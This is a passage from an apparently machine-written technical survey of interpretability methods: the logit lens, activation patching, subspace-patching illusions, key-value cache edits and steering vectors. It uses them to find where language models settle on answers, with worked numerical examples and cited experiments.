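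Later work from Rana's project tested four models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on short factual questions instead of letters. For the first half to two thirds of the layers, the last token's state had only a weak trace of the answer, and moving it almost never produced the right one. Then, within about one layer, states with the same answer gathered around a common average. From there on, moving a state to another answer's average changed the reply. When the model was wrong, the right answer was often a close second at this depth. The groups kept tightening for about ten more layers, so an answer can be read and edited while the states are still changing.

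*Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) measures preferences from attention, without using the output step. It scores how closely each attention head's query matches its key for each option, then counts how many heads match each option best. In a 28-layer model, all 28 heads in the first layer favoured option A, whatever the correct answer was. Around 43% of the way through the model, up to 25 of the 28 heads in a layer favoured "I don't know", even on questions that the model went on to answer correctly. That preference had almost vanished by 70%. In the last third of the layers, agreement among the heads distinguished correct answers from wrong ones. An early preference for A can therefore be a real effect of position, not only an error from the lens.

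### Changes in the geometry of many prompts

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, looked for the transition in the intrinsic dimension of hidden states. This is the smallest number of coordinates that can describe where a set of points lies. Points along a curved wire have an intrinsic dimension of 1, even though the wire bends through three dimensions. One of their estimators uses the ratio $\mu$ of each point's distance to its second-nearest neighbour and its distance to the nearest. In $d$ dimensions,

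$$P(\mu > x) = x^{-d}.$$

Half the points on a wire have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as their nearest, but only one in 32 does when $d = 5$. Across 28 open-weight models, most estimates of $d$ fell between 5 and 37, although each hidden state had 768 to 4,096 numbers.

The intrinsic dimension of the feed-forward outputs typically rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Joshi and colleagues compared this pattern with how often the logit lens gave the correct answer at each layer. On science and mathematics questions from MMLU, the sharpest rise in accuracy always followed the peak. On COPA, a test of cause and effect, accuracy rose as the dimension fell. They stress that the evidence is correlational.

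There are further reasons not to treat the peak as the moment of decision. The peak is in the dimension of what the feed-forward part adds at a layer, whereas accuracy is measured from the whole state, whose dimension changes more smoothly. Because accuracy is measured with the plain logit lens, a sudden rise may show when answers become readable rather than when the model chooses them. Most importantly, intrinsic dimension is calculated over a set of prompts, so it can't show when the model decides on any one of them.

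Bhatt, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Choice*, followed the same multiple-choice questions, asked in different languages, through the layers. The hidden states were very similar across languages overall, but small differences appeared as the decision developed. A layer that suits English prompts therefore needs checking before use with another language.

### Comparing the depths

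| Study | What marks the transition | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | The set of possible answers becomes fixed | Around the middle |
| Wong and colleagues | The winning option is readable after the list | Middle layers |
| Wong and colleagues | The letter is readable just before the answer | Late layers |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Copying the last token's state switches the letter | Layer 24 of 32 |
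| Wiegreffe and colleagues | The letter's lens score rises most | Layers 26 and 29 of 32 |
| Haim and McNamee | Edits to the last token take over from edits to the input | Start of the last third |
| Rana, later work | Moving the last token's state changes the reply | After half to two thirds |
| *Listening to the Wise Few* | Agreement among attention heads separates right from wrong | Last third |
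| Joshi and colleagues | Lens accuracy rises most sharply on MMLU science | After a mid-network peak in dimension |

The results from editing the last token's state are the most comparable, because they all measure the depth at which that state starts to determine the output. This depth ranges from about 50% to 75% of the way through the network, and differences in task and model could explain the range. The lens and probe results depend on what a particular readout can extract, so a difference of a few layers between them means little.

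Studies appear to disagree about whether the answer is settled in middle or late layers, mostly because they measure different token positions. Wong and colleagues look at the end of the option list, where the model may already have chosen the content of its answer. The editing studies look at the last token, which the choice has to reach before the model can express it. The answer can therefore be settled at the end of the option list while it is still absent from the last token.

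### Choosing a layer

The right layer and token position depend on which stage the experiment is about. For the preference for an option's content, the hidden states at the option texts and the line breaks after them are better candidates than those at the last token, and the middle layers are the place to start. For the choice of letter, the last token is the natural choice, in the layers after the transition.

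An edit to the last token's state may have no effect before the transition even if the edited information is relevant, because later attention can bring the answer in from other positions. After the transition, a successful edit is less informative the deeper the layer, because at the last layer the last token's state completely determines the output. The earliest layer at which an edit works is the best indication of when the choice reached the last token.

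Published layer numbers are only a starting point. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the key layers differed between models and with the number of example questions in the prompt. Joshi and colleagues found that larger models tended to peak in dimension earlier. It is safer to locate the transition by patching the last token at every layer, using the same model and prompt format as the main experiment but different questions.

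Lens margins are easiest to interpret beyond that depth. At each layer, a researcher can check whether the margin's sign matches the final answer more often than a constant guess of the most common answer would. If it doesn't, the margin at that layer provides no information about individual questions.

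## How to test cause by replacing hidden states

Patching tests whether a hidden-state change caused the answer to change. The experimenter copies the hidden state from one run over the matching state in another run and records how much the decision margin changes.

### A patch step by step

Suppose a model prefers A to B by 1.2 nats on the original prompt, and a rewrite lowers this margin to −0.8.

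1. Run both prompts. Save both margins and the last-token state at the chosen layer in each run.
2. Run the rewrite again, overwrite its last-token state at that layer with the original's, and let the remaining layers compute as usual.
3. Record the new margin. If it is +0.4, the patch has recovered 1.2 of the 2.0 nats that the rewrite removed, or 60%, and has restored the answer.
4. Patch in the other direction, from the rewrite into the original run. If the margin falls from 1.2 to 0.5, the patch has reproduced 35% of the rewrite's effect.
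5. Overwrite a state with its own saved copy. The margin should not move by more than the noise floor, and if it does, the code is faulty.

The percentages in steps 3 and 4 can differ because the later layers combine the patched state with a different set of surrounding tokens. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) calls the two ways of patching installation and removal. Installation copies a value from an input that shows a behaviour into a matched input that doesn't, which measures how far the value suffices to produce the behaviour. Removal does the reverse and measures how much the model relies on the value being replaced. For hidden-state directions that separate known from unknown items, Gemma and Llama showed opposite imbalances between the two tests, so one test can't replace the other.

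The effect of a patch also needs comparing with the effects of other edits:

| Control | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random direction, same size | Any disturbance of this size would have the same effect |
| Direction perpendicular to the correction, same size | The same, with no accidental overlap with the correction |
| Correction taken from another item | The correction is generic, such as a push towards one answer letter |

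The first two controls usually give similar results, since a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the correction anyway. A correction from another item is a stricter test, because it is a difference that real prompts produce.

### Moving failed rewrites back towards the original

Hu and colleagues patched rewrites that had caused Qwen3-32B to answer exam questions wrongly. They used 187 failures, all from questions with at least one other rewrite that the model answered correctly. After layer 54 of 64, they moved the last-token state part of the way back to its value under the original wording:

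$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{rewrite}} + s\,(h_{\text{original}} - h_{\text{rewrite}}).$$

| Share of the way back ($s$) | Average gain in margin (nats) | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.11 | 17.6% |
| 50% | 2.27 | 51.3% |
| 75% | 3.48 | 69.0% |
| 100% | 4.79 | 80.7% |

The average margin rises almost in a straight line, by 1.1 to 1.3 nats for each quarter of the way. A stable region would produce a flat stretch, and the average shows none, although averaging could hide sharp jumps that occur at different points for different rewrites.

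The team also pushed states farther from the original, using rewrites that the model had answered correctly. Increasing the distance by half lowered the margin by 0.53 nats on average and made 9.6% of the answers wrong.

Even the full patch left 19% of the failures unrepaired. The attention layers after layer 54 still use the other tokens' states, which come from the rewrite. This late in the network, the high repair rate is not very surprising by itself.

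The controls are more informative. For 72 of the failures, Hu and colleagues moved the state halfway back, then tried random edits of the same size:

| Direction of the edit | Average gain in margin (nats) | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the original state | 2.153 | 51.4% |
| Random | 0.013 | 2.8% |
| Random, perpendicular to the correction | −0.005 | 1.6% |

This rules out the possibility that any disturbance of that size would repair the answer. But each correction came from the original wording of the same question, so the result is not evidence that a single direction repairs every failure.

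They also compared layers, keeping the size of the edit fixed for each question. The average gain in margin rose from 0.02 nats at layer 40 to 0.47 at layer 54, then fell slightly to 0.42 at layer 56. Closeness to the output doesn't fully explain these differences, because layer 56 is closer than layer 54 but had a smaller effect.

### Changing the direction but not the size

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the direction of a hidden-state change matters when its size and local gain stay the same. They paired a failed rewrite of a question with a successful rewrite of the same question. They then took the part of one rewrite's change that was perpendicular to the incoming change and rotated it to match the other's direction. As a control, they rotated the perpendicular part by the same angle in random directions.

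On 44 MMLU questions, the direction from the successful rewrite repaired 33 failures (75%), compared with about 39% for random turns. The direction from the failed rewrite broke 34% of the correct answers, compared with about 1% for random turns. Random turns probably repaired answers more often than they broke them because any turn away from the harmful direction can improve a failed answer, while breaking a correct answer requires a turn towards a harmful direction.

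On ReClor, only seven questions met the numerical conditions for this test. The swap corrected five wrong answers and made two correct answers wrong. These experiments show that direction affects the answer even when size and gain are fixed. However, the eligible questions are a selected group, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in general.

In Gemma 4 31B, the team patched much earlier, after layer 38 of 60. Restoring the whole last-token state in 24 failures raised the margin by 0.86 nats on average and repaired four of them. Random edits of the same size are a weak control in this model because they badly disrupted answers that had been correct, so a correction could beat them just by doing less damage.

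They therefore used corrections from other questions, together with a mirror image of each. The mirror image is the same size as the borrowed correction and brings the state equally close to the original at layer 38, but in a different direction. The results show that a correction can bring the hidden state closer to its original value without restoring the answer. When the corrections came from another type of rewrite, their mirror images removed more than twice as much of the displacement at layer 45 (2.17 against 0.92) but repaired three of 96 trials, compared with five for the borrowed corrections.

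### A null result and a new rule

The next experiments on Qwen replaced a smaller part of the computation, the output that an attention layer adds to the last token's state. Putting the original's attention output into the rewrite should raise the rewrite's margin, and putting the rewrite's attention output into the original should lower the original's margin. The score is the average of these two effects, minus the same average for random edits.

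The first test covered every eligible rewrite, whether or not it had changed the answer, and showed no clear effect. The scores for three types of rewrite were −0.07, 0.03 and 0.09 nats, and all three confidence intervals included zero. The edit still brought the states about 10% closer to the original's at the end of the stretch of layers. Only three of the 244 rewrites were failures, and the edit repaired none of them.

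The average effect may be small because the patch undoes part of what a rewrite did, whether the rewrite was harmful or helpful. In the data used to choose the layer, the score for layer 54 before subtracting random edits was +0.38 nats where a rewrite had lowered the margin and −0.40 nats where it had raised it, so averaging over all rewrites nearly cancels the effect.

Hu and colleagues then used a new rule to choose a layer by its effect on failures. They selected the attention output of layer 54 and fixed this choice before testing 250 new ReClor questions. Of 621 eligible rewrites, 27 caused failures. The patch repaired 13 of these, while none of 108 random edits (four per failure) repaired any. Over all 621 rewrites, the average effects were again close to zero, and their intervals included zero.

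The 13 repairs are much better evidence than 13 repairs in the original data would be, because the rule was fixed in advance and the questions were new. They don't reverse the null result, which concerns the average rewrite. The 27 failures also come from only 21 questions. Random directions are an easy control to beat here, because a failure is by definition a case where the rewrite lowered the margin, and only the patch contains information about the original run.

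### Option order and answer letters

A patch that restores the right answer may do so simply by pushing the model towards that answer's letter. In one check, the team relabelled a question's options so that the correct letter changed from D to B, and the model still answered correctly. Applying the correction computed under the old labels then lowered the margin from 5.75 to −0.50 nats, because it pushed the model towards D.

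They then presented the options in four orders and computed a new correction for each. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all four orders under the original wording. Of the rewrites of these questions, 32 failed in at least one order, for a total of 37 failures.

| Source of the correction | Failures repaired |
|---|---|
| Same question, same order | 16 of 37 (43%) |
| Another question with the same correct letter | 10 of 148 (7%) |
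| Another question with a different correct letter | 4 of 148 (3%) |
| Random direction | 0 of 148 |

All the borrowed and random corrections were the same size as the question's own correction. Corrections from other questions with the same correct letter repaired some failures, so part of the effect may be a general push towards that letter. But the question's own correction repaired failures about six times as often, so such a push can't explain most of the effect.

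In the same experiment, 28 of the 32 affected rewrites failed in only one of the four option orders, three failed in two, one failed in three, and none failed in all four. Failure therefore usually depends on the combination of wording and option order, so someone who tested only one order would wrongly blame the rewrite alone.

A correction from one order of the answer options also may not work in another. When the team copied the original prompt's attention output from the old order into a run with a new order, the model chose the letter that was correct in the old order in 400 of 1,614 cases, compared with eight without the edit. These edits were typically about five times as large as the normal corrections, which may explain part of the effect. The result still fits the evidence that models bind the answer to a letter in late layers.

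### How much of a rewrite's effect a patch reproduces

Patching one hidden state can have a different effect from rewriting the question, which changes the whole computation. Hu and colleagues measured this difference on 601 pairs of original and rewritten ReClor questions. The rewrites changed the margin by an average of 1.15 nats, ignoring sign. Copying only the rewrite's last-token state after layer 54 into the original run changed it by 0.90 nats. Within each pair, the two effects differed by 0.39 nats on average, about a third of the average effect of a rewrite.

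Patching the last-token state after layer 52 left a gap only two layers later, equal to 48% of the natural change at layer 54. This gap came from other tokens, through attention. A patch's effect is therefore not the same as the effect of the rewrite, even at a late layer where the patch usually restores the answer.

### Identical words, different stored states

A change in hidden states that also changes the text a model writes can affect a later choice in two ways. The model may respond to its own words, or to stored internal states that the words don't show. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) separates these two effects by holding the words fixed.

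The method uses the key-value cache. As a model processes text, each attention layer computes a key vector and a value vector from every token's hidden state and saves them for processing later tokens. Replacing the cache therefore replaces the internal record of the earlier text in one step.

In each session, the model visited two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". It visited each place six times and wrote a short description every time. During the visits to one zone, the researchers added a vector to the hidden states at the middle layer. The vector came from the difference between passages about pleasant states, such as relief, and unpleasant ones, such as dread. They then stopped adding it and asked the model which zone it would continue in. A positive margin means the model prefers the zone where the vector was added.

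Added vectors changed the descriptions as well as the internal states. To separate these effects, Berg and Kaiser computed the margin once with the original cache and once after the model had reread exactly the same text without any added vector:

$$m_{\text{original cache}} = \underbrace{m_{\text{reread}}}_{\text{effect of the words}} + \underbrace{(m_{\text{original cache}} - m_{\text{reread}})}_{\text{effect of the stored states}}.$$

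Both terms rose with the strength of the pleasant vector in OLMo-2-32B. But the hidden effect could depend on the words, for example if the model was more likely to choose a zone when a cheerful text matched a pleasant state. A second design rules this out by keeping the words the same at every strength. The model writes all the descriptions without the vector, and the researchers add it only while the model rereads the text to build the cache. The hidden effect remained. In one session, the margin was 1.78 nats with the ordinary cache and 3.53 nats with the altered one, so the change to the stored states multiplied the odds by almost six, though the model chose the same zone both times.

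The hidden effect was similar in size in both designs. Three of the seven models showed a detectable difference between them, equal to 11 to 16% of the effect. In most models, reversing the vector while rebuilding the cache reversed the effect and could change the choice even when the text favoured the altered zone. The effect also remained when the researchers removed the descriptions and left only the zone's name.

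Random vectors of the same length had much smaller effects, centred near zero in OLMo. Berg and Kaiser also tried vectors for indoor against outdoor, large against small, and fast against slow. Some of these moved the margin the same way whether added or subtracted, which suggests that altering a zone generally makes the model less likely to choose it. This is a good reason to test both signs of any edit.

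The effect was robust in five of the seven models. In Qwen3-32B, it appeared only when the model was asked which zone to avoid, and in Gemma-3-27B it shrank at the highest strengths. The edits were also large. At full strength, the added vector was 30% as long as a typical hidden state in OLMo and 70% as long in Mistral-Small-24B. The experiment therefore shows that a model can store such a change and act on it later, but it doesn't show that the states a model forms while reading ordinary text influence its choices in the same way.

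The model seems to have stored the zone as good or bad. When the text described visits by a person called Maya, altering her visits shifted the model's own choice about as much as altering its own visits had, with ratios between 0.99 and 1.08 in three models. Berg and Kaiser stress that none of this establishes that the models experience anything. The zones also have no real content, so the model has little reason to prefer either. The same stored change might not overcome a strong preference between meaningful options.

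### From 17 to 15 with the same first digit

*When Every Choice Is Correct* describes a much smaller edit that changes the second digit of an answer but not the first. Asked to "Pick one integer in the inclusive interval [1, 30]", Qwen3-4B answers 17. Raising the activation of one feed-forward unit in layer 29 from −9.86 to −8.04 at the last position before the answer changes the answer to 15. The model still writes "1" first, and the edit is no longer active when the model processes that digit, but the margin of "7" over "5" for the next digit falls from +0.390 to −0.030 nats.

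The text is the same in both runs up to this point, so the influence must reach the second digit through the cache. Only the entries for the edited position in layers 30 to 35 differ, because the edit comes after attention in layer 29. Exchanging all of these entries between the runs also exchanged the answers, as it had to. Exchanging only those in layers 32 and 33 gave a partial effect:

| Patch | Margin of 7 over 5, before | After | Answer |
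|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entries into the unedited run | +0.390 | +0.104 | Stays 17 |
| Unedited entries into the edited run | −0.030 | +0.257 | Changes from 15 to 17 |

Both patches moved the margin by about 0.286 nats, or 68% of the edit's effect. Only the patch to the edited run changed the answer, because that run started 0.03 nats from a tie, while the unedited run started 0.39 nats from one. Counting only changed answers would wrongly suggest that these entries matter in only one direction.

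A similar problem arises when looking for the responsible attention head. Editing one head in layer 33 raised the margin by 0.153 nats, which was enough to restore 17. Editing the layer's other 31 heads together raised it by only 0.034 nats, but that also restored 17. Both edits initially contributed about the same amount to the margin, 0.022 and 0.023 nats. The difference in their final effects came from the feed-forward parts of the last two layers. When the experimenters held the outputs of those parts fixed, the gap fell from 0.119 to 0.002 nats.

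The experimenters chose this prompt after seeing its answer switch. Of the eighteen prompts they had tested, it was the only one where an edit changed the leading answer, and its margin between 17 and 15 was 0.39 nats, compared with a median of 19.8. On another prompt, a slightly stronger edit lowered the margin of "7" over "5" from 10.93 to 10.57, and the answer remained 17. Of twelve further wordings, only one met the conditions for the test, and its answer also stayed 17. The experiment is good evidence that an edit can act through stored states while the visible text stays the same, but it provides little evidence of how often such an edit would change an answer.

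### What a successful patch does not prove

A part of the model that can change an answer may contribute little to the differences in output between ordinary prompts. For example, setting the unit in layer 29 to zero raised the share of 17s in Qwen3-4B's answers from 2% to 77% when the range was 1 to 40. *When Every Choice Is Correct* then gave the unit values that it naturally takes under a different instruction, and measured how far the output moved towards what the model produces under that instruction. A score of 1 means the two outputs match completely, and a negative score means the output moved away.

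| What the experimenters replaced | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The single unit | −0.06 | −0.04 |
| The whole hidden state after layer 29 | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The unit is a powerful control point, but on average it carries almost none of the natural difference between these instructions.

Patching only some directions of a hidden state has a further problem. A subspace patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, from run A into run B, is

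$$h_B' = h_B + \big((h_A - h_B)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how such a patch can succeed by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose one part of a model produces two numbers. The first differs between the runs, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 on real text, but would raise the margin by 2 nats if it were 1. Let the state be (1, 0) in run A and (−1, 0) in run B, and choose $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The patch gives

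$$h_B' = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The margin rises by 2 nats because the patch has turned the difference in the ignored number into a value of the second number that never occurs naturally. This rise can be mistaken for evidence that the patch transferred information from run A. Makelov and colleagues call the ignored direction causally disconnected and the unused one dormant. Replacing both numbers gives (1, 0), which leaves the margin unchanged and exposes the mistake. So whenever a subspace patch works, it makes sense to patch the full state at the same place too. If the subspace patch has a larger effect than the full patch, it may be producing the same kind of false result.

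The risk is greatest when a program searches for the direction that works best. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find directions that match the variables of a proposed algorithm. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, measures how closely the model's outputs after patching agree with the algorithm's. A dormant direction can raise this score as easily as one the model normally uses.

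Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it can also cover intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. This reply weakens the claim that illusions are common, and means that failing the test doesn't prove an explanation wrong. But the two-number example holds however common illusions are, so a successful subspace patch alone still doesn't show that the model normally uses that subspace.

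Patching a whole hidden state avoids the search for a direction, but it can create combinations that never occur in ordinary runs, such as the last token's state from one prompt with the other tokens' states from another. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that patching estimates include interaction effects that grow with the distance between the two states. Results are therefore easier to interpret when the prompts are closely matched.

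The software library *reward-lens* (2026) offers an automatic check based on *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025). It measures how far a patched state $a$ is from the mean $\mu$ of natural states, allowing for their covariance $\Sigma$:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu)}.$$

By default, the library flags states with $D$ above 2. That cut-off is much too low for hidden states unless $D is corrected for the number of dimensions, because natural states from a normal distribution in 4,096 dimensions typically have a $D$ of about 64. The researcher could set a better cut-off using the distances of held-out natural states. The library also labels a flagged state harmful only if the patch has a sizeable effect, but patching a real mechanism would also have a sizeable effect.

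*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* cites earlier findings that redundancy, like self-repair, can hide the effect of a patch. If either of two heads can supply the answer, patching one changes nothing, and only patching both would reveal their role.

To test whether the model normally uses a feature, an experimenter needs feature values that occur on real inputs and more than one kind of patch. Besides installation and removal, Che and Li propose downstream rescue, in which the experimenter disrupts an earlier part of the model, then restores only the feature and checks whether the behaviour returns. Suppose the disruption lowers a margin from 1.5 to 0.3 nats and restoring the feature raises it to 1.2. The feature then accounts for 0.9 of the 1.2 nats lost. Even this result depends on the method, since Che and Li found that the effect of one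 set of grammatical features varied with how they wrote the values into the model.

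## How to test cause by adding a steering vector

Steering adds the same vector to the hidden state on every prompt, so a researcher can vary the vector's strength and plot how the decision margin changes. Unlike patching, it doesn't require a matched run for each prompt.

### Building the vector

The usual method starts with two sets of prompts that differ in one property, such as whether they describe pleasure or pain. The researcher records the hidden state at the same layer and position for every prompt, averages each set and subtracts one average from the other:

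$$v = \bar h_+ - \bar h_-.$$

If the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 2), the steering vector is their difference, (2, −1). Averaging removes most of what varies among prompts within a set, but it keeps every consistent difference between the sets. If the pleasure prompts are also longer, part of the vector may represent length.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses two sets of 500 texts. One set contains generated texts that express a concept, such as joy. The other contains either texts that express the opposite or texts that the model generates from an empty prompt.

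While the model runs, the researcher replaces $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative strength moves the state towards the second set. Some papers first scale $v$ to length 1, so that the strength equals the distance moved, while others keep its original length. Some edit the hidden state only at the last token, and others edit it at every prompt token. The same strength can therefore have very different effects in different papers.

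### The dose curve and the linear prediction

A dose curve plots the margin against the strength. To draw one, the researcher runs the same items at several strengths, including zero and negative values. If the readout is linear with direction $g$, the curve is a straight line:

$$m(\alpha) = g \cdot (h + \alpha v) = m(0) + k\alpha, \qquad k = g \cdot v.$$

The margin reaches zero at a strength of $\alpha^* = -m(0)/k$, which is the clean margin divided by the size of the slope. With a clean margin of 1.2 nats and a slope of −0.3, a strength of 4 produces a tie and anything stronger flips the answer. If every item has that slope, a strength of 4 flips the answers to items with clean margins below 1.2 nats and doesn't change the answers to items with larger margins.

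The slope can also be predicted without any steering. Because $v$ is a difference of averages,

$$k = g \cdot \bar h_+ - g \cdot \bar h_- = \bar m_+ - \bar m_-,$$

which is the difference between the average margins of the two sets of prompts. If these are 2.0 and 0.5 nats, each unit of strength should add 1.5 nats. A measured slope far from this value shows that the readout isn't linear at that layer.

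The final normalisation bends the line. Take the state (2, 1, 1), the readout direction (0.5, 0, 0) and the vector (−1, 0, 1):

| Strength | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | Very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin without normalisation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | −1.00 | −4.00 | No limit |
| Margin with RMSNorm | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.32 | −0.51 | −0.61 |

Both curves cross zero at the same strength because RMSNorm can't change the sign. But extrapolating from the normalised curve's initial slope of −0.24 would put the flip at 0.71/0.24, or about 3, instead of 2. If the vector is added before the last layer, later layers can bend the curve further. The initial slope is useful for choosing which strengths to test, but the flip point has to be measured.

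### Assumptions behind the straight line

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reach the same straight line by treating the model's log-odds as a belief in a concept. They assume that:

- a hidden state is a sum of concept directions that are nearly perpendicular to one another;
- a linear classifier can read the belief from the state, with weights that point along the concept's direction $d$;
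- the probability of the matching answer equals the belief.

Adding $\alpha d$ then raises the log-odds by an amount proportional to $\alpha\|d\|^2$, whatever the prompt. Their full model also includes the number $N$ of examples in the prompt that show the behaviour:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = a\alpha + b + \gamma N^{p},$$

where $p$ is an exponent that they fit to the data. With $a = 1$, $b = -4$, $\gamma = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, the behaviour becomes more likely than not after 16 examples. Steering at a strength of +1 lowers that to 9, and −1 raises it to 25.

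The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say certain things, such as things a narcissist would say. Across five sets of questions, predicted and measured probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98 at steering strengths left out of the fit. The probabilities are averages over 100 random prompts per condition, so the good fit doesn't show that each item's margin follows a straight line.

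The model holds only for steering strengths from −3 to 3 in three of the sets and from −1.5 to 1.5 in the other two. At larger strengths, the probability of the matching answer returned to 0.5, even with many examples in the prompt. Bigelow and colleagues also found that steering usually works in only one or a few layers, and that it had no clear effect in phi-4-mini-instruct.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues study a simplified model with no layers or normalisation. Each context has its own freely chosen hidden state, and the readout is linear. They assume that concepts are separate groups of tokens, that each context contains tokens from only one group, and that the model has learned the training probabilities perfectly.

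In this model the margin between any two tokens is linear in the strength, but a single token's probability usually rises and then falls. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1 and −1, which change by 0, 1 and 2 per unit of strength. The second token's probability is 26% without steering, 42% at a strength of 1 and 5% at a strength of 5, while its margin over the first token rises steadily from −1 to 4. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in real models, so a drop in an answer's probability doesn't show that steering has stopped increasing its margin over a rival.

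When the same vector is added at every prompt position in a real transformer, the logits provably approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt as the vector's strength grows. This happens because the added vector becomes much larger than the original state, while normalisation keeps the result finite.

This could explain the return to 0.5 that Bigelow and colleagues observed. "Yes" matches the persona in half of their questions and "No" in the other half, so a model that gives the same probabilities for every question would match the persona with an average probability of exactly 0.5, even if it strongly favoured "Yes". Plotting the margin of "Yes" over "No" would distinguish such a preference from indifference between the two answers.

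### A pain and pleasure vector

*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* tests two steering vectors on Gemma-2-9B-it in a game where the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and receives that many points. Some prompts attach pain to choosing 3, and others attach pleasure to choosing 2. The first vector is the average state for pleasure prompts minus the average for pain prompts. The second is the output vector for "2" minus that for "3", which is the readout direction before normalisation. Both have length 1, and the experimenters added them to the last token's state after layer 15 of 42.

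| Vector | Slope near zero | Margin of 2 over 3 at −200 | At 0 | At +200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure minus pain | 0.00 | −0.31 | 1.25 | 2.19 |
| Aligned with the output scores | 0.41 | −57.9 | 1.25 | 51.1 |

The linear rule predicts a tie after adding about 3 units of the output-aligned vector (1.25/0.41). Linear interpolation between the pleasure vector's values at 0 and −200 gives a tie at about −160, so the pleasure vector has to move the state roughly 50 times as far.

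The output-aligned vector is mainly a check that the code works. It raises the score of "2" relative to "3" by construction, so its success is not evidence about how the model weighs pain against points.

The paper suggests that the pleasure vector's flat response near zero may reflect poor alignment with the decision or resistance to small changes. Rounding could also explain it. Nearly all the reported margins are multiples of 1/16 (0.0625) of a nat, so rounding would hide the shift of only 0.016 nats that the straight line predicts at a strength of 2.

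The model probably doesn't normally use this difference at layer 15 to choose. Replacing the last token's state with either the average pleasure state or the average pain state left the margin at exactly 1.25. Only much larger shifts had a visible effect.

The same vector correlated strongly with the probability of "2" when only "2" and "3" counted (0.938), but only weakly with the probability of "2" among all tokens (0.198). This is another reason to plot the margin.

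### Natural-sized and conventional vectors

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tests whether a successful steering vector recreates the state the model normally has when it performs a task. Qwen2.5-7B had to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B had to translate English words into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten worked examples and then a new word. In a second version of the prompts, the researchers shuffled the examples' answers, which hid the task.

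The experiment used a function vector, made by averaging the outputs of a few attention heads over 45 correct prompts. It added this vector to the last token's state in 64 new shuffled prompts, at a layer and strength chosen on separate data. The outcome measured was the margin between the right answer and an alternative.

To get a reference effect, they patched the last token's state from the correct prompt into the shuffled run at the chosen layer and every later one. This raised the margin by 4.41 nats in Qwen and 2.64 in Llama, and the models preferred the right answer on all 64 prompts. The table gives every other effect as a share of this increase in margin.

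| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| State from the correct prompt, one layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, conventional size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Correct-minus-shuffled direction, conventional size | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| Another task's function vector, conventional size | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random direction, conventional size | 0.175 | −0.316 |

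"Natural size" is the distance between the correct and shuffled states at that layer, with a median of 2.74 in Qwen and 0.78 in Llama. The conventional vectors were 77 times as long in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. They changed the answer, while a natural-sized change had almost no effect.

The weak effect at natural size can be explained without a threshold. If the effect were proportional to strength, the natural-sized vector would have an effect of 0.544/77 = 0.007 in Qwen, which is what Shih and colleagues measured. The same calculation gives 0.032 in Llama, about twice the measured value. At least in Qwen, the vector seems to work the same way at both sizes, but the natural change is too small to have much effect.

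The choice of layer probably explains much of the result. The researchers added the vectors after layers 7 and 8, but the vectors came from attention heads in layers 16 to 18 in Qwen and layer 13 in Llama. The last token's state at layer 7 can't yet contain the output of heads in layer 16, so restoring that state should do little. The experiment shows that steering can succeed at a layer where the model doesn't normally hold the relevant information, but not that natural-sized changes are ineffective at every layer. Shih and colleagues note that they tested only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

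The last three rows of the table show how much the vector's direction matters at the conventional size. In Llama, only the vector for the right task had a large effect, but in Qwen, a vector for a different task worked slightly better than the right one. Successful steering in Qwen is therefore weak evidence of what the vector represents.

### Steering reasoning that the model doesn't write out

Some models reason before they write anything, by feeding a hidden state back in as the next input instead of producing a word. In *When Steering Fails in Latent Reasoning*, Huang and Qi (2026) compared these models with versions that write out their reasoning. They steered each towards a different sentiment, political stance or degree of truthfulness, and measured how far the hidden state moved along the relevant direction.

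In Llama-3.1-8B the strongest steering moved the states by similar amounts, 11.9 standard deviations with written reasoning and 13.4 with latent reasoning. The outputs differed much more. Huang and Qi subtracted the total probability of words expressing the original stance from that of words expressing the target stance:

| Change after steering (percentage points) | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
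|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, sentiment | +5.20 | +0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, politics | +2.10 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | +1.50 | +0.07 |
| Llama-2-7B, sentiment | +10.24 | +2.62 |
| Llama-2-7B, politics | +0.96 | +0.05 |
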